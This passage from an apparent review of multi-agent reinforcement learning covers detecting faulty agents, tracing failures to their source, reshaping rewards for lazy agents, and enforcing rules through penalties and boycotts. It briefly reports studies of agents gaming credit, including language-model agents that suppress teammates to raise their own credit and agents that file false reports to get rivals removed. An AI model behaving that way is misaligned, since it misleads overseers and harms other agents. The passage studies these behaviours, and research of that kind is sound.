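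In these cases, the policy graph alone came within about 0.01 of the combined detector's AUC. But it failed when the readings were wrong, with an AUC barely above 0.5 on the large grid. A controller with inverted readings still reacts to what it receives, so its decisions can form as varied a graph as before.

The link divergence did worse than guessing on the large grid. Its AUC was 0.34, so it usually ranked anomalous controllers as more trustworthy than healthy ones. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of 0.66, but on the small grid the original ranking was correct for inverted readings, with an AUC of 0.719. A designer would therefore need to know the fault in advance to decide which way to read the measure.

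Results on the small grid were generally poor. A baseline that checks the consistency of agents' messages averaged 0.632 there over the three faults Murimi tested it on, slightly above the single forest's 0.612 on the same faults. The paper has no large-grid results for that baseline.

### Why low reward is a poor clue

Ranking agents by reward is an unreliable way to find the faulty one. In a road network, a controller's reward depends heavily on the traffic its neighbours send it. If a jammed light has 12 cars waiting on its side road but sends enough traffic east to leave 30 waiting at the next junction, the healthy controller at that junction gets the lower reward and is ranked as the more likely fault. A compromised controller might even improve its own reward by moving its queues into its neighbours' lanes.

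Murimi's reward ranking scored exactly 0.500 in every cell of the table. An uninformative ranking would normally vary a little around 0.5, as random flagging did (0.523 on the small grid and 0.497 on the large one). One possible explanation is that the records gave every agent the same shared reward. All the agents would then tie, and the AUC counts a tie as half a success. The paper doesn't explain the score, so the score is weak evidence about local rewards.

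Observation z-scores measure how many standard deviations an agent's observations lie from their usual values. They have a similar weakness because a jammed light changes the queues that its neighbours measure. On the small grid, they did worse than chance at ranking fixed-phase and coordinated controllers. On the large grid, they were the best detector in the table for wrong readings, probably because those faults alter the observations directly. Their overall average on the large grid was 0.663, not far behind the single forest's 0.727, which makes them a stronger alternative than the reward ranking.

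Murimi also tried to correct faults by cutting the communication links of flagged controllers, without retraining the policy. This missed the preset criteria for success across the conditions, and in one test with noisy readings it made matters significantly worse. Cutting a link keeps bad information from reaching neighbouring controllers, but cars from a jammed light still reach their intersections.

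### Tracing a failure back

*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding the source of a failure, which it calls "Patient-0". The method first finds the agent whose policy becomes unstable earliest, then checks whether another agent caused that instability.

The check for instability uses each agent's policy and its current observation *o*. Let *a** be the action that the policy currently rates most likely, and define a cost *J*(*o*) = −log π(*a** | *o*), which is low when the policy strongly favours *a**. The method changes the observation by a small amount η, keeps *a** fixed, and compares the new cost with a straight-line prediction from the old one:

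*R* = *J*(*o* + η) − [*J*(*o*) + ∇*J*(*o*) · η]

The gradient ∇*J* is the slope of the cost, so *R* is the part of the change that the slope does not account for. For small η, *R* is about ½ ηᵀ*H*η, where *H* contains the second derivatives of *J* and describes its curvature. A large *R* means that a small change in the observation could sharply alter the policy's choice.

For example, suppose a robot passes to the left of an obstacle with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10*o*)), where *o* is the obstacle's distance in metres to the right of the robot's path. At *o* = 1, the robot almost always passes on the left, and a shift of 0.1 metres gives an *R* of about 0.00002. At *o* = 0, the two sides are equally likely, and the same shift gives 0.12. The robot is working properly in both cases, but *R* is larger in the second because the robot is at the point where its preferred side changes.

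The method records each agent's normal range of *R* in runs without faults and flags an agent when its *R* rises well above that range. The first agent flagged becomes the initial suspect.

This score never uses the action the agent takes. In the experiments, the attacker replaces one agent's action with a harmful one but leaves its policy intact. The attacked agent's *R* therefore changes only if its observations change, while the attack may push a healthy teammate directly into a difficult decision. In one five-agent run, the attack hit agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the first alarm, at step 7, was for agent 1. Agent 3's score stayed comparatively low.

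To correct such mistakes, the second stage uses a critic, a network that estimates an agent's future reward from the overall situation and all agents' actions. Shefin and colleagues negate this estimate to get a cost. For a suspect *i* and a teammate *j*, they calculate *g*, the slope of *i*'s cost as *j*'s action changes, and *H*, which here is the curvature of that cost. They combine these as *D* = *g*ᵀ*Hg*.

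When *D* is positive, *i*'s expected reward falls at an increasing rate as *j* drifts further in the direction that lowers it most steeply. For example, the first 10 centimetres of drift might lower it by one point and the next 10 by three, so small errors by *j* can quickly become large problems for *i*. When *D* is negative, each further bit of drift lowers it by less.

The influence of *j* on *i* is then a sum over the steps before the alarm where *D* is positive. Each step contributes the gap between *j*'s *R* and its normal value, with more weight on recent steps. The method moves from the suspect to the teammate with the most influence on it, treats that teammate as the new suspect, and repeats. It stops when no remaining influence is large enough or the trail would loop. In the five-agent run, the trail led from agent 1 back to agent 3.

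If an attacked agent's *R* stayed exactly at its normal value, the formula would give it an influence of zero, however much harm its actions did.

### What happens if the wrong robot is corrected

For example, suppose three warehouse robots share an aisle. A steering fault makes robot A drift towards the middle. Robot B is coming the other way and has to choose which side to pass on, while robot C works further along. Each robot's instability score is normally 1, and the detector flags any robot whose score exceeds 3.

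| Robot | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (faulty) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The detector flags B at step 3 and A at step 4. To find the cause, the trace weights steps 1, 2 and 3 by 0.25, 0.5 and 1. If *D* is positive for A's effect on B at steps 2 and 3, A's influence is 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 1.0 = 1.3. If *D* is positive for C's effect on B only at step 3, C's influence is 0.1. The trace moves to A because A's influence is larger, and it stops there if neither of A's teammates has a growing effect on A.

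Without the trace, the system would correct B. Suppose a healthy robot delivers ten loads an hour. A's fault cuts its own deliveries to two and B's to six, because B keeps having to dodge A. C still delivers ten, so the team delivers 18. If the system removed B, C would take over B's route and have to dodge A, so A would deliver two loads and C six, for a total of eight. Removing A instead would let B and C deliver ten each, for a total of 20.

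A reward penalty would instead teach B to slow down less, even though B may have slowed down because that was the safest way to pass A. It would not improve A's steering. Removing B would also stop the original alarm, so the correction could look successful until C's score rose and the system corrected the wrong robot again.

### How often the trace finds the source

Shefin and colleagues tested the method in Simple Spread, where three or five agents move to cover a set of landmarks, and in a SMAC battle with three agents. They used two learning algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. MADDPG trains a critic for each agent that takes all agents' actions as input. HATRPO limits how far each update can change a policy. Its critic doesn't take actions as input, so the researchers trained an extra critic on recorded runs for the analysis.

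| Environment | Algorithm | First suspect correct | Wrong suspects corrected | Correct after tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% |
| | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% |
| | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% |
| SMAC, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% |
| | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% |

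The first stage was usually right, so the trace had few errors to correct. With five agents, the trace corrected fewer than half of them. Shefin and colleagues attribute this to influence being spread thinly over more teammates, and they credit HATRPO's better results to smoother gradients. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent anomaly detection, includes a harder version of the same problem. Detectors generally found errors that started a chain slightly less often than they found isolated ones.

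The final accuracy reported for MADDPG on SMAC doesn't match the other figures. If the first stage was wrong in 16% of cases and the trace corrected 70.8% of those, the final accuracy should be about 95%, not 88.2%. Perhaps the correction rate leaves out some errors, such as runs where no agent was flagged, or the trace replaced some correct suspects with wrong ones. The paper's text also gives a correction rate of up to 76.9% for SMAC, which doesn't match its table.

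Another experiment tested whether the slope and curvature identify dangerous moments. The researchers attacked the same agent twice with the same strength, once when its influence on a teammate was high and growing, and once when that influence was low and not growing. In Simple Spread, the high-influence attack caused longer instability in 71 to 82% of the pairs. In SMAC, it did so in only 54.5% of pairs with MADDPG and 59.7% with HATRPO, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

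Comparing the pairs by reward instead gave results between 47.7% and 62.3%. Shefin and colleagues conclude that reward misses weaknesses that their method detects. Another possible explanation is that the moments their method identifies as critical are not much worse for the team's task. A designer who cares mainly about reward would want to know which explanation is correct.

Gradients describe the effect of small changes in an action, but a fault can change an action completely. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) instead considers how the outcome would have differed if an agent had acted otherwise. Working this out from recorded data requires assumptions about cause and effect in the environment. Even with a good causal model, there may be no single correct way to divide responsibility. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent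 Sequential Decision Making* (2021) compares several methods and finds trade-offs between desirable properties.

### What the two methods need

Both methods use policies that are fixed after training, and both studies simulate the faults. *BARD-MARL* can handle many anomalous agents at once, but Murimi tested it only on traffic grids controlled by BayesG. It needs every agent's observations, actions and rewards from a whole run, along with the link probabilities. Outside an experiment, it would also need a threshold or an estimate of how many agents are anomalous, because nobody would know the true number.

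Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure has a single source. If A's steering and B's brakes failed together, the trace could show one failure as a consequence of the other. Their method needs access to every policy's internals and to a critic that takes all the agents' actions as inputs, which an outside inspector probably wouldn't have. As with the action predictors, the number of directed pairs of agents grows quickly, to 9,900 in a team of 100.

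In a road network, checking only neighbouring junctions could avoid most of that growth. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 links between neighbours, or 360 directed pairs. BayesG's critics already take neighbours' actions as inputs, so a designer might be able to use these critics to trace faults, though neither study tried this.

Neither method has been shown to work while the agents are running. Murimi's detector runs after the traffic simulation has finished, and Shefin and colleagues leave online detection to future work. Their first stage could probably run online, since it needs only each agent's policy, its current observation and a record of its normal scores. Used alone with MADDPG in the five-agent task, that stage would identify the wrong agent, or none, in about one case in eight.

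## Penalising agents that contribute nothing

Action prediction does not detect idleness that an agent learned in training. Designers can instead correct a lazy agent while the team is still learning, most directly by changing its reward.

### How a shared reward produces lazy agents

Suppose four warehouse robots each receive a reward of +5 whenever any of them delivers a load. Robots 1 to 3 are fairly competent, and together they make a delivery in 60% of one-minute periods. Robot 4 is still clumsy. If it waits by the wall, it earns 0.6 × 5 = 3 a minute on average. If it joins in, it gets in the way, the delivery rate falls to 50%, and it earns 2.5. Its learning algorithm therefore assigns a higher value to waiting than to helping, so robot 4 helps less often and gets little of the practice that would make it useful. As the others improve, the reward for waiting rises, reaching 4.5 a minute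 at a delivery rate of 90%.

Contributing nothing is mostly a failure of learning. When agents share the whole reward, an agent that could raise the team's reward by helping would also raise its own. It may stay idle because it hasn't discovered how to help, because the task needs a partner that never arrives, or because the team has no use for it. Deliberate free-riding makes sense only if effort brings a penalty that falls on the agent alone, such as a robot having its battery use deducted from its own reward.

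Larger teams make the learning problem harder. If every robot's hourly deliveries vary independently by the same amount, one robot accounts for 25% of the variation in a four-robot team's reward, but only 1% in a 100-robot team's. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the more general point that as teams and environments grow, each agent's actions affect an ever smaller part of the outcome.

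### Withholding the reward

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, withhold the team reward from any agent that did nothing to cause it. Each agent *i* has its own network, which estimates *Q*ᵢ(τᵢ, *a*ᵢ), the future reward it can expect if it takes action *a*ᵢ after the history τᵢ. The update after each step is:

*Q*ᵢ(τᵢ, *a*ᵢ) ← (1 − λ) *Q*ᵢ(τᵢ, *a*ᵢ) + λ [*c*ᵢ *r* + γ max *Q*ᵢ(τᵢ′, *a*′)]

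Here λ is the learning rate, *r* is the team reward, γ is the discount, and the maximum is over the agent's next actions. The only change from ordinary independent Q-learning is the factor *c*ᵢ, which is 1 if the agent's observations caused the reward and 0 if they didn't. For example, suppose robot 4 values waiting at 3, the learning rate is 0.1, and a teammate's delivery earns the team a reward of 5. Ignoring future rewards, robot 4's estimate rises to 3.2 if *c*ᵢ is 1 and falls to 2.7 if *c*ᵢ is 0.

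The idea of "cause" here comes from Granger causality. One series of numbers Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. In a companion paper, *Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), the same researchers express this as transfer entropy:

*T* = *H*(reward | past rewards) − *H*(reward | past rewards and the agent's past observations)

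*H* is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If past rewards leave a 50% chance of a reward at the next step, the uncertainty is one bit. *T* is one bit if the robot's observations determine whether that reward will come, and zero if they add no information beyond past rewards.

However, the main method calculates neither quantity. Pina and colleagues instead wrote a simple test by hand for each environment.

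| Environment | Task | An agent gets credit for a positive reward if |
|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | Four agents hunt two prey; a catch takes at least two agents and pays each of the four +5 | a prey was in its view just before |
| Lumberjacks | Four agents cut down trees, some of which need several agents at once; each tree pays everyone +5 | a tree was in its view, and it could see enough agents, including itself, to cut one down |
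| SMAC, 3 against 3 and 5 against 5 | The team earns reward for damage and victory | an enemy was within its sight range (everyone gets the victory reward) |
| Warehouse | Four agents carry boxes in pairs, for +2 per lift, +5 per delivery and −5 at the wrong station | it was carrying a box at the moment of the reward or just before |

They compared these agents with independent learners that always received the full team reward, training each kind six times. In the warehouse, agents trained with the causal test earned a much higher team reward. In one sample episode there, the four causal agents carried roughly equal numbers of boxes, while one independent learner carried almost none. In Lumberjacks, the independent learners never achieved a good reward, but the causal agents eventually matched QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents together by combining their individual value estimates into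 one for the team. All three methods solved predator-prey and the smaller SMAC battle. In both, the causal agents learned sooner than QMIX, and the independent learners performed slightly worse by the end.

These results show that a designer who knows the task well can write a useful credit rule. They provide less evidence about causality, because most of the rules test whether an agent had an opportunity to contribute. A predator that watches two teammates catch a prey gets full credit, while one that drove the prey towards them and then lost sight of it gets none. The rules also contain hints about good play, such as staying near trees and teammates, and the trained lumberjacks stayed much closer together. A plain bonus for staying close might have worked as well, but Pina and colleagues didn't test one.

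Taken literally, the warehouse rule also sets *c* to 0 whenever the reward is negative. That would cancel the −5 penalty for using the wrong station, so the agents would learn to use the right one only because its reward is greater than 0.

### Learning the test from data

Hand-written tests require someone who already knows what a contribution looks like. Pina and colleagues therefore also trained a network to infer credit from recordings of successful episodes, using a method called amortized causal discovery. One part of the network estimates which agents' observations caused the reward, and another part uses only those estimated links to predict the next observations and rewards. Wrong links tend to make the predictions worse, so training the network to predict accurately also improves its estimates of the links. Unlike the hand-written tests, this network needs every agent's observations.

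They compared its judgements with those of the hand-written rules:

| Environment | Same judgement | Undeserved credit | Credit wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| SMAC, 3 against 3 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| SMAC, 5 against 5 | 87% | 12% | 1% |

The network rarely withheld credit from an agent that deserved it. These errors would be false positives in a detector of lazy agents, but the paper uses that term for undeserved credit. Pina and colleagues argue that undeserved credit does less harm because it only returns the agent to ordinary independent learning. That is reasonable, but many lazy agents may then go uncorrected. The percentages are shares of all judgements, and the paper doesn't report how many of those judgements were of agents that had contributed nothing. If the share in predator-prey was 40%, the network missed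 29 of every 40 such cases. Always giving credit would then have matched the rule 60% of the time, not far below the network's 68%.

The learned test still changed what agents did. When five SMAC units fought a single enemy, only two of the five independent learners learned to shoot, while all five did with the learned test. Pina and colleagues accept that some agents are superfluous in easier versions like this one, but argue that an agent that never learned to help would be useless in a harder task or a new team. This seems right, but they didn't test it by moving agents to such a task or team. A designer who uses a learned test should also give it the unadjusted team reward, because otherwise the test's own penalties will be part of the data it uses to judge agents.

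### Paying agents for their influence

Designers can also pay active agents more. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for the influence an agent has on its teammates:

reward of agent *i* = team reward + α × (sum of *i*'s causal influence on each teammate)

The influence of *i* on *j* is the mutual information between *i*'s action and *j*'s next state, given *i*'s current state. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose robot A blocks robot B in a narrow aisle, and B can advance only if A moves. If A is equally likely to stay or move, its influence on B is log 2, or about 0.69. If A is alone at the far end of the warehouse, its influence is zero.

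One network predicts each teammate's next state, and another estimates a lower bound on the mutual information. The actions in the replay buffer come from a mixture of old policies, so the method replaces them with uniformly random actions when it estimates influence. Without this replacement, the team did worse in a hunting task with five predators.

Du and colleagues tested the bonus on three tasks in particle worlds, with teams of three to five agents. It generally beat the underlying algorithm, MADDPG, and two other methods that reward influence or coordination. The advantage was small with four predators, and one competing method did equally well when three agents had to space themselves along a line. In the five-predator task, they tried five values of α between 0 and 0.5, and 0.01 worked best.

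A large α could be a problem because influence can be harmful. Robot A has the same influence on B whether it clears the aisle or blocks it, since the measure depends on the situation and not on the action A chooses. Only the team reward favours clearing the aisle, so an influence bonus that outweighs the team reward could teach A to linger in the aisle.

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, instead measure an agent's effect on its surroundings. Their method, LAIES, divides the environment's state into an internal part, which describes the agents themselves, and an external part, such as the enemy units. An agent is "fully lazy" if its action has no effect on the external state. A learned model predicts the next external state for the action taken and for every available alternative. The agent's bonus is based on the difference between the prediction for its action and the average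 prediction for the alternatives. Another bonus rewards the effect of the team's joint action. They report that LAIES outperformed earlier methods on versions of SMAC and a football simulator in which rewards are rare.

A more recent method, FIM, rewards influence only on things that are hard to change. *Center of Gravity-Guided Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Lee and Han, 2025) illustrates it with two agents and two boxes. A box moves one cell if one agent pushes it and two cells if both do, and the agents can get a box to the wall in time only if they push it together. QMIX failed at this task. With a bonus for moving boxes, the agents pushed more but kept switching between boxes. FIM also increases the bonus for a box they have already been pushing, and only this combination solved the task consistently.

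FIM calculates each agent's contribution separately but then adds the contributions into one team bonus, so an idle agent still receives a bonus for its partner's pushing. The method makes useful feedback more frequent, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of assigning credit to individual agents.

### When a reward change leaves the best policy unchanged

Any reward adjustment might make agents pursue the adjustment at the expense of the task. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one form of adjustment avoids this. In potential-based shaping, the designer assigns a number Φ(*s*), called a potential, to every state, and adds the following to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′:

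*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

For example, a robot's potential could be minus its distance in metres from the loading dock. If γ is very close to 1, the robot earns about 1 for each metre it moves towards the dock and loses about 1 for each metre it moves away, so driving in a circle earns it almost nothing.

The proof is to sum the discounted adjustments over an episode of *T* steps. They are γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀), then γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁), and so on, and all the terms cancel except γ^*T* Φ(*s*_*T*) − Φ(*s*₀). If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to 0, the total is −Φ(*s*₀), whatever the agent did in between. Subtracting the same number from every policy's return can't change which policy is best.

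Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. Shaping shifts each agent's return by a constant whatever its teammates do, so its best reply to them stays the same. The Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, are therefore unchanged. In 2012, they showed that the potential may also change over time. The shaping terms still cancel as long as the value added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. Shaping might still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. For example, if a team could do well using either of two docks, shaping might affect which one it chooses.

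A penalty triggered by a detector is usually not potential-based. If a robot loses 3 units of reward every time the detector flags it, nothing later cancels the loss. A designer could fix this by giving the robot a potential of −3 while it is flagged and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the robot would lose 2.97 when flagged, gain 0.03 for each further step it stayed flagged, and get 3 back when the flag cleared or the episode ended, for a discounted total of zero.

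Such a penalty can give a robot an early hint that it should try something else. It can't deter a robot for which idleness is the best policy, perhaps because using its battery lowers its reward. To deter that robot, or one that breaks rules deliberately, the designer has to change which policy is best, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

Withholding the team reward isn't potential-based either. Pina and colleagues prove only that learning converges with the factor *c* if it would have converged without it. They don't prove that the agents converge to the team's best policy. More generally, the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary adjustments for individual agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) argues that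 even the best individual shaping can leave a team in a suboptimal equilibrium.

Some recent systems try to give agents individual feedback within the safe, potential-based form. *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases each agent's potential on whether it has completed its own assigned task, and removing this shaping made learning much worse. *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses large multimodal models to compare agents in pairs and judge which contributed more, then turns the results into potentials. The guarantee would fail if the system scored the same moment differently when agents enter it and when they leave it.

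### A robot that is right to wait

Suppose robot 3 waits at a blind crossing to stop the other robots from colliding. The team earns 10 if robot 3 waits there and 8 if it leaves to carry loads. The reward is shared, so robot 3 receives the same amount and learns to wait. If a detector misclassifies it as a lazy agent and subtracts 3 from its reward whenever it waits, waiting earns it only 7. Robot 3 then learns to carry loads instead, and the team's reward falls from 10 to 8.

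Withholding the reward would be even harsher. Under the carrying test from the warehouse experiment, robot 3 would receive a reward of 0 while it waited and guarded the crossing.

The influence bonuses treat robot 3 differently. Du and colleagues' bonus would probably reward it for standing where its actions affect others. LAIES would reward it if leaving the crossing changed the external state at the next step, but not if the first collision came ten steps later. FIM could even penalise it for waiting, because FIM subtracts the average change that random actions would cause from the change the agent's action causes. If a robot holds a box still, and random actions would let the box slip by half a cell on average, the robot's contribution is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

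Liu, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be lazy even if it affects external states. An agent with no immediate effect, such as a guard, may also be wrongly judged lazy when it is doing its job.

### Smaller, temporary and counterfactual adjustments

Any penalty below 2 would leave waiting as the better choice for robot 3. So would a penalty of 3 if the detector flagged the robot only half the time, because it would lose 1.5 on average and waiting would still be worth 8.5. But small penalties add up, and losing 0.1 at each of 30 steps also comes to 3, ignoring discounting. The best evidence for small adjustments is Du and colleagues' finding that 0.01 was the best weight, although that was for a bonus in a single task.

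A designer could penalise lazy agents temporarily to make them practise, then remove the penalty to make the original best policy optimal again. Robot 3 would then have to rediscover that waiting is useful, and it might not if it had largely stopped exploring. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that a reward that produces cooperation early in training may produce defection later, as the agents' policies change. That is a reason to review penalties during training, but it isn't evidence that removing them works. Pina and colleagues kept their causal factor throughout and didn't test removing it.

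Tying credit to what would have happened otherwise is the most promising reply. COMA, a well-known algorithm, compares the value of the action taken with the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely its policy is to take each one:

credit = *Q*(*s*, **u**) − Σ π(*a*′) *Q*(*s*, *a*′, teammates' actions)

If robot 3 is equally likely to wait or move, and waiting is worth 10 to the team and moving 8, the average is 9, so waiting gets a credit of +1 and moving gets −1. For an idle robot whose waiting is worth 6 and whose moving is worth 8, waiting gets −1 and moving gets +1. The same formula rewards the guard for waiting and penalises the idle robot for waiting, without testing whether either one moves. It doesn't change the ranking of a robot's actions, because it subtracts the same average from each.

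Counterfactual credit relies on accurate estimates of the alternatives. *VERA* (2026) scores eight candidate actions for an agent while holding its teammates' actions fixed, without simulating how teammates would react or what would happen later. The paper warns that this can bias the credit when an action that looks good for one agent has side effects the score leaves out. Robot 3's departure from the crossing could be such a case, because the collisions come later. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), which deals with teams of language models, also warns that one agent might take over the work and suppress the others to increase its own counterfactual credit.

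In *Overcoming Environmental Meta-Stationarity in MARL via Adaptive Curriculum and Counterfactual Group Advantage*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined counterfactual credit with opponents whose strength changed as the team improved. In a SMAC battle of five units against six, QMIX's win rate rose from 45–60% to 75–90%. Because they changed both the opponents and the credit, this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the credit.

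Researchers could test this more directly by adding a guard post to Pina and colleagues' warehouse, where every rewarded job involves carrying a box. They could then check whether each method gets the idle robots moving while the guard stays at its post.

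## Making rule-breaking unprofitable

Suppose robot 3 has its own reward and can wait its turn at the loading dock, but earns 2 extra points a round by jumping the queue. Potential-based shaping can't deter it because such shaping doesn't change which behaviour earns the most reward, so designers need a penalty that does.

Say that a detected deviation costs the robot 10 points, and that it keeps the 2 points it gained. If the detector catches it with probability *p*, jumping the queue earns 2 − 10*p* on average, which is negative once *p* exceeds 20%. (If the robot also had to give back the 2 points, the cut-off would be about 17%.)

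That calculation leaves out false positives. If the detector flags a waiting robot with probability *q*, the robot loses an average of 10*q* points, and deviating is worse than waiting only when *p* − *q* exceeds 20%. With a false positive rate of 5%, the detector has to catch more than 25% of deviations, and each compliant robot loses an average of 0.5 points a round. If the penalty deters every robot from deviating, all flags are false positives, and a team of 100 robots loses an average of 50 points a round.

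In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain divided by *p* − *q*, so no penalty works if *p* equals *q*. With a hit rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, any penalty above 2.22 is enough, and a compliant robot loses about 0.11 a round. If the hit rate is only 30%, the penalty has to exceed 8, and a compliant robot loses 0.4. A designer can therefore make up for a weak detector with a harsher penalty, but compliant agents then lose more to false positives.

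A penalty also deters an agent only if the agent can work out what the penalty is for. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a newcomer into a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, and publicly marked every violation. The best language model they tested finished its task without breaking the rule in only 55.3% of episodes. The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but struggled to learn the rule from seeing others sanctioned.

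### Boycotting the rule-breaker

A fine requires someone with the power to impose it. In *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019) designed a system for agents that have separate rewards and no authority above them. A detector uses each agent's sequence of actions, rewards or both to classify it as compliant or defective. The compliant agents, which the researchers assume make up at least 80% of the population, then boycott the defective ones.

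In the main scenario, five agents collect apples on a 20-by-20 grid. A tree dies if agents take more than five apples from it, and a new tree appears somewhere else. Agents may not collect more than three apples at a time. Four agents obey this rule, and one takes up to five. Detection is trivial because counting the apples an agent takes always gives the right answer.

The boycott enters through the reward from which the compliant agents learn:

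adjusted reward = own apples − *B* × average apples collected by the flagged agents

*B* is the boycotting ratio. If *B* is 1 and a compliant agent collects two apples while the only flagged agent collects five, the compliant agent's adjusted reward is 2 − 5 = −3. If it had reached the tree first and left the flagged agent only three, its adjusted reward would have been at least −1. Compliant agents therefore learn to take apples that the flagged agent would otherwise get, even when easier ones are available. They observe the detector's output, so they can learn to limit this behavior to times when an agent is flagged.

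Sun and colleagues trained the agents for 30,000 episodes at each ratio and then counted the apples per episode:

| Boycotting ratio | Each compliant agent | Defector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no boycott) | 976.0 | 1,063.3 |
| 0.5 | 963.8 | 1,013.9 |
| 1 | 949.5 | 891.7 |
| 1.5 | 948.6 | 871.7 |
| 2 | 909.9 | 818.0 |

When all five agents complied, each collected 984.7 apples. An agent therefore collected more by defecting if there was no boycott or the ratio was 0.5, but not if the ratio was 1 or above. At a ratio of 1, the boycott reduced the defector's total by about 172 apples and the four compliant agents' combined total by about 106. At a ratio of 2, the compliant agents' combined loss was larger than the defector's (264 apples against 245).

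In a second scenario, one agent is stronger than the others and the rule concerns how agents learn. To discourage greed, each agent must replace its reward with −1 whenever its last three rewards add up to more than 2. Nobody can directly observe whether the strong agent follows this rule, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer it from sequences of rewards. The network was highly accurate, and longer sequences improved its accuracy. A ratio of 1.5 was needed to make defection unprofitable. At that ratio, the strong agent collected 869.6 apples if it defected and 887.2 if it complied.

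### Does compliance become an equilibrium?

To test this, Sun and colleagues returned to the first rule with ten agents. Eight always complied, and the other two could each comply or defect. The researchers trained the agents separately for each combination, with a boycotting ratio of 2, and measured what each of the two agents collected:

| This agent | The other agent | Without boycott | With boycott |
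|---|---|---|---|
| complies | complies | 728.1 | 728.1 |
| defects | complies | 935.0 | 481.0 |
| complies | defects | 677.4 | 683.1 |
| defects | defects | 844.2 | 677.8 |

Without the boycott, an agent gets more apples by defecting whatever the other agent does, so the Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. With the boycott, an agent gets more by complying in either case, so the equilibrium is for both to comply. But if the other agent defects, complying is better by only 5.3 apples, less than 1%, and the researchers report no margin of error, so a few more training runs could reverse that comparison.

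The boycott hurts a lone defector, who collects 481.0 apples, much more than a pair, who collect 677.8 each. The formula uses the average harvest of the flagged agents, so with two defectors, taking an apple from one of them improves a boycotter's adjusted reward by only half as much. This may explain part of the difference. If so, the deterrent would weaken as defectors became more common. Sun and colleagues leave open how many compliant agents the method needs.

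These payoffs also give a rough estimate of how good the detector must be. This assumes that in each episode the agents either boycott every defector throughout or boycott nobody, and that the payoffs stay as measured. A lone defector stops profiting once the chance of detection exceeds 46%. If the other agent is also defecting, the chance has to exceed 97%. The detector can therefore be mediocre when defection is rare, but must otherwise be nearly perfect.

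The researchers don't test false positives, which could do more harm than the basic condition suggests. A wrongly flagged agent would lower the average harvest of the flagged group and weaken the boycott of the real defector. If the wrongly flagged agent followed the formula literally, it would also subtract its own apples from its reward. With a ratio of 2 and no other flags, it would receive a reward of −1 for every apple and learn to stop collecting them.

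The payoff table also has no row for an agent that complies but doesn't boycott. In the first scenario, each compliant agent lost 26.5 apples by boycotting at a ratio of 1. An agent that left the boycott to others would presumably keep most of those apples and still benefit if the defector were deterred. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, and *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) warns that cooperation can collapse if every agent leaves the punishing to others. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) describes a public goods game in which agents that contribute but don't punish always earn more than punishers. One remedy in that game is for punishers to punish these agents too, although doing so further reduces their own payoff. In the apple scenario, this would require a second detector to judge whether an agent is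 boycotting. That may be possible, since the network was able to infer an agent's reward rule from its harvest.

It is also unclear whether the apple rule is worth enforcing in this simulation. Five agents collect about 4,924 apples when all comply and 4,967 when one defects, and the two agents in the payoff table both do better if both defect. A new tree replaces every dead one, so breaking the rule does little long-term harm in the simulation, although Sun and colleagues say it sacrifices long-term sustainability for short-term gain. The payoff analysis shows that a rational agent should switch to complying, but the defectors were built to defect, and no agent in the experiments switches.

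All agents in these experiments trust one detector. If agents accused each other instead, a defector could use accusations to get its rivals boycotted. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found this problem with language-model agents that could have competitors removed by reporting them. In two of their three environments, compliant agents were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers. Removing agents for false reports also removed some that had made honest mistakes. Giving less weight to future reports from unreliable agents avoided this.

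### Paying with influence over training

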